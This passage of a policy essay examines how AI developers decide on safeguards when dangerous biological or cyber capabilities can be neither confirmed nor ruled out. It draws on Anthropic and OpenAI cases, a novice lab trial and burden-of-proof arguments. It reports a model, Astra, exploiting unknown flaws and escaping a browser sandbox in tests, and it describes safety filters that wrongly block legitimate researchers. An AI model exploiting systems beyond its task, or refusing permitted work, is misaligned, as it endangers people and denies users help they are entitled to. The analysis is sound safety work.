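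The first exception could reintroduce the closed-world assumption. A company that hasn't looked for new capabilities will have no record of any, and may honestly conclude that nothing has changed. It would be safer to require evidence for that conclusion, such as a repeat of the most important tests with the best methods now available. The Code requires some of the work this would take. Signatories have to run lighter tests at chosen trigger points throughout a model's life, monitor the model after release, and give independent evaluators access to the version with the fewest safeguards, which is the right version for testing inability.

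### Released weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of the control these procedures depend on. Each user decides which software to run, how much to fine-tune the model and whether to remove its refusals, and the developer can't take the copies back.

An expiry date is also much less useful for a claim about released weights. When a claim about a hosted model expires, the developer can retest the model and switch it off if the result is bad. Once the weights are released, the developer cannot stop people from running the model, and can only warn them if the claim is found to have become false. The claim therefore has to hold for as long as anybody is likely to use the weights, or the developer has to show that the harm would be acceptable after it fails.

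Costs keep falling during that time. If restoring a dangerous skill takes $100,000 of fine-tuning today and the cost halves every two years, it will take $6,250 after eight years. A claim that assumes misusers can spend at most $50,000 may be accurate today, but it would fail after two years, when the cost reaches that figure. The developer needs a large margin at release because it can't add one later.

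The Code of Practice lists withdrawing or recalling a model as a possible response to unacceptable risk. For released weights, a recall could stop official downloads and perhaps persuade some companies to delete their copies, but it wouldn't remove any configuration from C. Staging access before the weights are released is more useful. The Code gives this as an example of a safety measure, in which the developer starts with vetted users and doesn't publish the weights at first.

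Hosting a model before releasing its weights lets the developer collect evidence before taking a step it can't reverse. The developer learns which prompts and tools people use, but ordinary hosted use doesn't show what a determined person could achieve by fine-tuning the model. To find that out, the developer has to fine-tune the model itself, or pay outsiders to try, with at least the budget it expects misusers to have. If the results are unclear, it can keep the model on its own servers.

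## Deciding when a capability can be neither shown nor ruled out

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers because the test results are unclear still has to decide whether to offer it to users as it is, offer it with extra safeguards, or wait. The developer can't make that choice from the answer "unknown" alone, so it also needs a rule for acting on that answer.

### Three rules for acting on "unknown"

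The developer can treat an unknown capability as absent and leave out the safeguards, or treat it as present and install them. The developer can also estimate how likely the capability is to be present and weigh the drawbacks of the safeguards against the harm they would prevent.

Suppose using the safeguards means a loss of 2 units. A model that has the capability would cause a loss of 100 units without them and no loss with them.

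| Decision | Total cost if the model has the capability | Total cost if it lacks the capability |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 100 | 0 |
| Safeguards | 2 | 2 |

If p is the probability that the model has the capability, the expected cost is 100p without safeguards and 2 with them. The safeguards are worth having if 100p is more than 2, so if p is more than 2%. For safeguards that cost K and prevent a share s of a loss L, the condition is:

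p > K / (s × L)

If the safeguards prevent only half of the loss, p has to exceed 4%.

Treating "unknown" as "absent" sets p to zero. If the true figure is 10%, leaving out the safeguards leads to an average loss of 10 units, five times the cost of installing them. Treating "unknown" as "present" works badly when many capabilities are unknown. Suppose nobody has ruled out a thousand strange functions of a farm drone, each with a probability of 0.01% and the same costs as above. Safeguards against all of them would cost 2,000 units and prevent an expected loss of 10 units.

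Weighing probabilities against possible losses avoids both mistakes, but when the possible loss is very large, it often leads to the same decision as assuming the capability is present. If the loss were 10,000 units, the safeguards would be worth having at any probability above 0.02%, and few tests could bring the estimated probability below that.

### Why the probability is hard to estimate

The probability depends on judgement as well as test results. In an earlier example, an expert judged the chance of a capability to be 30%, and the model then failed a test that a capable model would fail 5% of the time. That lowers the estimate to 2.1%, which is still high enough that the developer should install the safeguards. If a capable model would fail only 4% of the time, the estimate falls to 1.7%, and the developer should leave them out. Nobody can measure this failure rate to within one percentage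 point, so choosing between 4% and 5% is also a judgement.

Insurers estimate the chance of a house fire from the records of millions of houses, but a developer estimating the chance that a new model has a capability has records of only a few earlier models, which differ from the new one in ways that matter. The developer often doesn't know whether even those models had the capability. It also has to estimate the loss, which depends on how many people would try to misuse the model and how many would succeed.

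A rough range can be enough, though. If experts disagree about whether the probability is 5% or 40%, the safeguards in the example are worth having either way. The estimate has to be precise only when the range includes the 2% threshold. So a company can reasonably act on a suspicion it can't quantify exactly, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025.

### Precaution without proof

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company requires as its models become more capable. In 2025, one of its thresholds concerned models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Models that reached this threshold needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which include filters that block a narrow range of information about biological weapons and stronger protection of the model's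 weights against theft.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with these safeguards without determining whether the model needed them. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some proxy tasks for weapons development. Some outside testers also found it qualitatively different from any model they had previously tested. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer rule out the need for ASL-3. It did not take the same precaution with Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model that had improved less and was not near the threshold.

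Anthropic continued to evaluate Opus 4 and said that it might remove the safeguards if the model turned out not to need them. This makes sense because testing can still be useful after a developer adds safeguards as a precaution. In the example with losses of 2 and 100 units, suppose there is a 30% probability that the model needs the safeguards. A perfect test would let the developer drop them in the other 70% of cases, saving 2 units each time, so the test would be worth up to 1.4 units.

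OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web, run programs and carry out long research tasks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines "High" biological capability as being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the system could do this, but treated the system as having High capability.

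The evidence was mixed. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave the agent 15 virology questions that OpenAI's earlier model o3 usually got wrong, and the agent failed them too. On ten biology questions that required a thorough literature search, it answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. Seven experts who tried a version without refusals found that its answers approached expert level on tasks that needed only knowledge. But it also got details wrong in ways that could waste months of a semi-experienced person's work and thousands of dollars.

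OpenAI's main reason was that its previous models had already been close to the threshold, and a series of seemingly minor gains could take a model past it. For example, if each new model is 5% better than the last, no single comparison looks alarming, but after ten models the total gain is 63%. This is a good argument against comparing a model only with its immediate predecessor.

Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee who believed that releasing the agent without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible", although the company couldn't say for sure that the agent would enable a novice to cause severe harm. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommends OpenAI's decision as a model for other developers. OpenAI used nearly the same wording for GPT-5 the following month.

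### From "cannot rule out" to "can" in 25 days

OpenAI faced the question again in August 2026, this time about hacking. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

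On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra had reached this level. The company began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent for risky actions and paused internal activities that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) adds that the framework required the company to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. Caution before release is important for this capability because a model that can break into computers could do so during training or testing.

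On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the additional evidence. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into attacks, but the company worried that some of the answers had been in Astra's training data. It therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that researchers had disclosed more recently in V8, which runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than OpenAI's previous model, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In separate expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took control of the computer when the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

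Treating "unknown" as "absent" for those 25 days would have been a mistake. The evidence comes from OpenAI itself, but a company has little reason to invent a finding that delays its product.

The case doesn't show that precaution is usually right. Astra's working attacks settled the question, but repeated failures might have left it permanently unresolved. It is therefore easier to confirm that a precaution was necessary than that it was unnecessary, so a list of resolved cases will make precaution seem necessary more often than it is.

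### A finding that a capability is absent

Developers still claim that their models lack some capabilities. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, it used two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with making known weapons and CB-2 for help with making new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model treats it as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities.

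The card's summary gives two reasons for the CB-2 finding. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had already judged to be below CB-2. Opus 5.5 also hadn't improved on several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in that model, and these limit how well it can replace scarce human expertise.

The comparison is only as reliable as the finding for Mythos 5.1. When Anthropic (2026) assessed that model's predecessor, Mythos 5, in June, it described the CB-2 judgement as much less clear than for previous models and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. OpenAI had treated small differences between models as a reason for caution because they add up, whereas Anthropic treated a small difference as a reason to carry over a finding that a capability was absent. Doing this once is reasonable,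 but it becomes riskier with each repetition.

The remaining weaknesses are better evidence because they don't depend on a comparison, but some may be easy to fix. *Claude Opus 5*, a review of the previous Opus model by the blogger thezvi, notes that Anthropic attributed that model's limits in biology partly to unproductive checking of its own work and a tendency to over-engineer. Better prompts or a better harness might reduce such habits, and a team of scientists could work around them. If the same is true of the weaknesses in Opus 5.5, a small change would remove them as obstacles.

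Whether a model reaches CB-2 also depends on how the threshold is defined. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party summary, the threshold used to cover models that could help moderately resourced teams with expert backing, but now covers only models that could replace world-leading specialists in developing a new weapon from start to finish. Anthropic calls this a clarification. If the summary is accurate, though, a model that saves such a team a year of work without replacing its best specialist might have reached the old threshold but would fall below the new one.

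When a threshold covers a whole project, it is also easier to argue that a model hasn't reached it than that it has. According to gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 Gap Shows Biorisk Thresholds Need Intermediate Warning Levels*, an AI-generated summary of a forum post, a developer needs evidence about the whole process to show that a model has reached the threshold, and it can't ethically test that process. The developer can conclude that the model hasn't reached the threshold just by pointing to one missing or uncertain step.

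A model that can't do step 4 can't do steps 1 to 6 by itself, but if it's uncertain whether the model can do step 4, the only justified conclusion is "unknown". The post proposes adding warning levels below the main threshold, with triggers that developers can measure, such as how much faster people complete a laboratory task with the model's help. Developers would commit to these triggers in advance and would have to explain any decision not to act on them. This seems a good idea because developers could act on partial evidence without having to claim that a model can build a weapon.

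Anthropic doesn't rely on the CB-2 finding alone. It released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the general-use versions of its Mythos-class models. These safeguards would still provide some protection if the finding is wrong, although the finding gives Anthropic a reason not to add stronger ones.

### What a laboratory trial found

The precautions of 2025 rested on the fear that AI models could help beginners do dangerous biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly divided 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, into two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic,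 Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including the Opus 4 series, without safety filters.

The participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete several tasks without human guidance. The core tasks, in order, were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that laboratories use to carry genes. Together, these tasks model how someone might build a virus from its genetic sequence.

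| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference is statistically significant. Hong and colleagues then combined the data from all the tasks, using a model they chose after seeing the results, and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The data are therefore compatible with AI lowering the success rate by about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. The AI group also did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, which suggests some benefit, but nearly all of it disappeared before the end of the sequence.

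The trial can't settle the question, mainly because only nine people completed the core sequence. If AI doubled the odds of success, about 12.3% of the AI group would complete it instead of 6.6%. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an effect of that size. A trial would need about 440 people in each group, by the usual approximation, to have a 90% chance of detecting it.

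The result is still some evidence against a large effect. If AI made no difference, each of the nine successful people would be about equally likely to come from either group, and the chance that exactly four came from the AI group would be 25%. If AI doubled people's chances of success, this probability would be 10%. Someone who initially thought there was a 30% chance that AI doubles success should lower that to about 15%. With the example's costs of 2 and 100, the safeguards would still be worth having, and the trial would reverse the decision only for someone whose initial estimate was between 2% and about 4.7%.

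The trial also measured the average effect on beginners using particular tools for eight weeks, whereas an inability claim has to cover the most capable user within the budget. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, because newer models and better software may help more. But success in the trial wouldn't have shown that a beginner could make a dangerous virus from start to finish, because the participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project.

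It isn't clear what result would have shown the capability. Anthropic's threshold was "significantly" helping people, and OpenAI's was "meaningfully" helping them. If AI does make success 1.4 times as likely, people could reasonably disagree about whether that meets either threshold.

The trial gives some support to the view that the fears of 2025 were exaggerated. In a survey, specialists and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core sequence. They overestimated both figures, especially the one for AI. A developer using such forecasts to decide on safeguards would have started with too high a probability. But the precaution may have been sensible when the companies took it, since Anthropic released Opus 4 before the trial began and nine months before the results came out.

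### What each mistake costs, and who pays

Precaution burdens legitimate users. Suppose researchers ask a model a million biology questions, and people who want to make a weapon ask it another hundred. If a filter wrongly blocks 1% of the researchers' questions, it blocks 10,000 of them, a hundred times the number of dangerous questions. Some of the blocked questions may concern vaccines or treatments, so the harm can go beyond inconvenience.

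Anthropic's changes suggest that its filters had been too strict. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false alarms, but still barred work in fields such as virology and toxicology, where legitimate researchers might also want help. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 passes most cybersecurity tasks to an older model, and that organisations whose biological research suffers can apply for verified access. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt long-running tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

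These drawbacks could continue indefinitely if the precaution lasts until someone proves that the capability is absent, because a critic can always suggest another prompt, tool or method. A company with a useful and harmless model could then never release it without restrictions. Developers can avoid this by stating in advance what evidence would be enough for them to loosen the safeguards, such as a trial that finds no benefit and is large enough to detect a doubling of beginners' success rate. They can also let vetted users work without some of the filters, as Anthropic planned to do in 2025.

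Treating "unknown" as "absent" has drawbacks too, but they affect different people. If a developer leaves out the safeguards and is wrong, many of the victims may never have used the model or had any say in its release. The developer saves the cost of the safeguards and earns money from sales. Suppose it would bear only 5 units of the loss of 100, through lawsuits and lost business. If it considers only its own costs, safeguards that cost it 2 units are worth having only when the probability exceeds 40%, rather than the 2% that would apply if it bore the whole loss. It could make this decision without being dishonest.

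The case for caution seems stronger when a mistake is hard to reverse and the capability is hard to observe. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that dangerous biological capabilities are harder to observe and measure than dangerous cyber capabilities, and that developers and governments have few established procedures for judging them. OpenAI could ask Astra to break into a test computer, but nobody can responsibly ask a model to help make a real weapon. For ordinary functions that could do only limited harm, such as a survey drone's ability to herd sheep, it makes more sense to release the product and fix problems as they appear.

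### Who has to prove what

Anthropic's 2025 policy required stronger safeguards if a model had reached a capability threshold, or if the company hadn't yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. The policy therefore treated "unknown" as "present" near the threshold. Anthropic could rule a capability out only by determining that the model was below the threshold by a sufficient margin. This is why it could activate ASL-3 without evidence that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

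The current version of the policy, adopted in February 2026, puts less emphasis on thresholds that evaluators rule in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, a set of third-party notes on an Anthropic system card. This can take more of the evidence into account, but it also makes it harder for an outsider to tell when the company has failed to meet its burden of proof, since there is no longer a single claim that it must prove.

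At OpenAI, the burden of proof has depended on the case. The company described treating ChatGPT agent as High as a precaution it had "chosen" to take, which implies that it could have chosen otherwise. When it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, the framework required it to slow down. Once the company decided that Astra was at that level, it needed a control argument instead of an inability argument, and had to show before release that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm.

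Other companies have made the same shift. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a 2025 blog post, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all moved within a few months from claiming that their models lacked dangerous biological capabilities to saying that the models might have them but were safe because of safeguards. According to the post, the companies' reports hadn't supported the earlier claims of absence. The companies released those earlier models anyway, so in practice critics had to show that a capability was present, often without access to the versions they needed to test it properly.

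In all these frameworks, the company that bears the burden of proof also decides whether it has met that burden. This is a serious weakness when the company pays for the safeguards and the public bears most of the possible harm. Anthropic and OpenAI publish much of their reasoning and use outside testers, so others can criticise their decisions, but usually only afterwards.

The same post also quotes clauses from the frameworks in force in 2025 that would let Anthropic and OpenAI lower their safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. Under OpenAI's clause, the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, the company must announce it, and its safeguards must remain stronger than the other developer's.

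These clauses have some logic. If misusers can turn to a rival's unprotected model and cause 90 of the 100 units of loss anyway, the first company's safeguards prevent only 10, and they are worth their cost of 2 only if the probability exceeds 20%. But the rival can make the same calculation. Each company might then conclude, without having learnt anything new about what its model can do, that its own safeguards aren't worth having, although they would be if both companies kept them.
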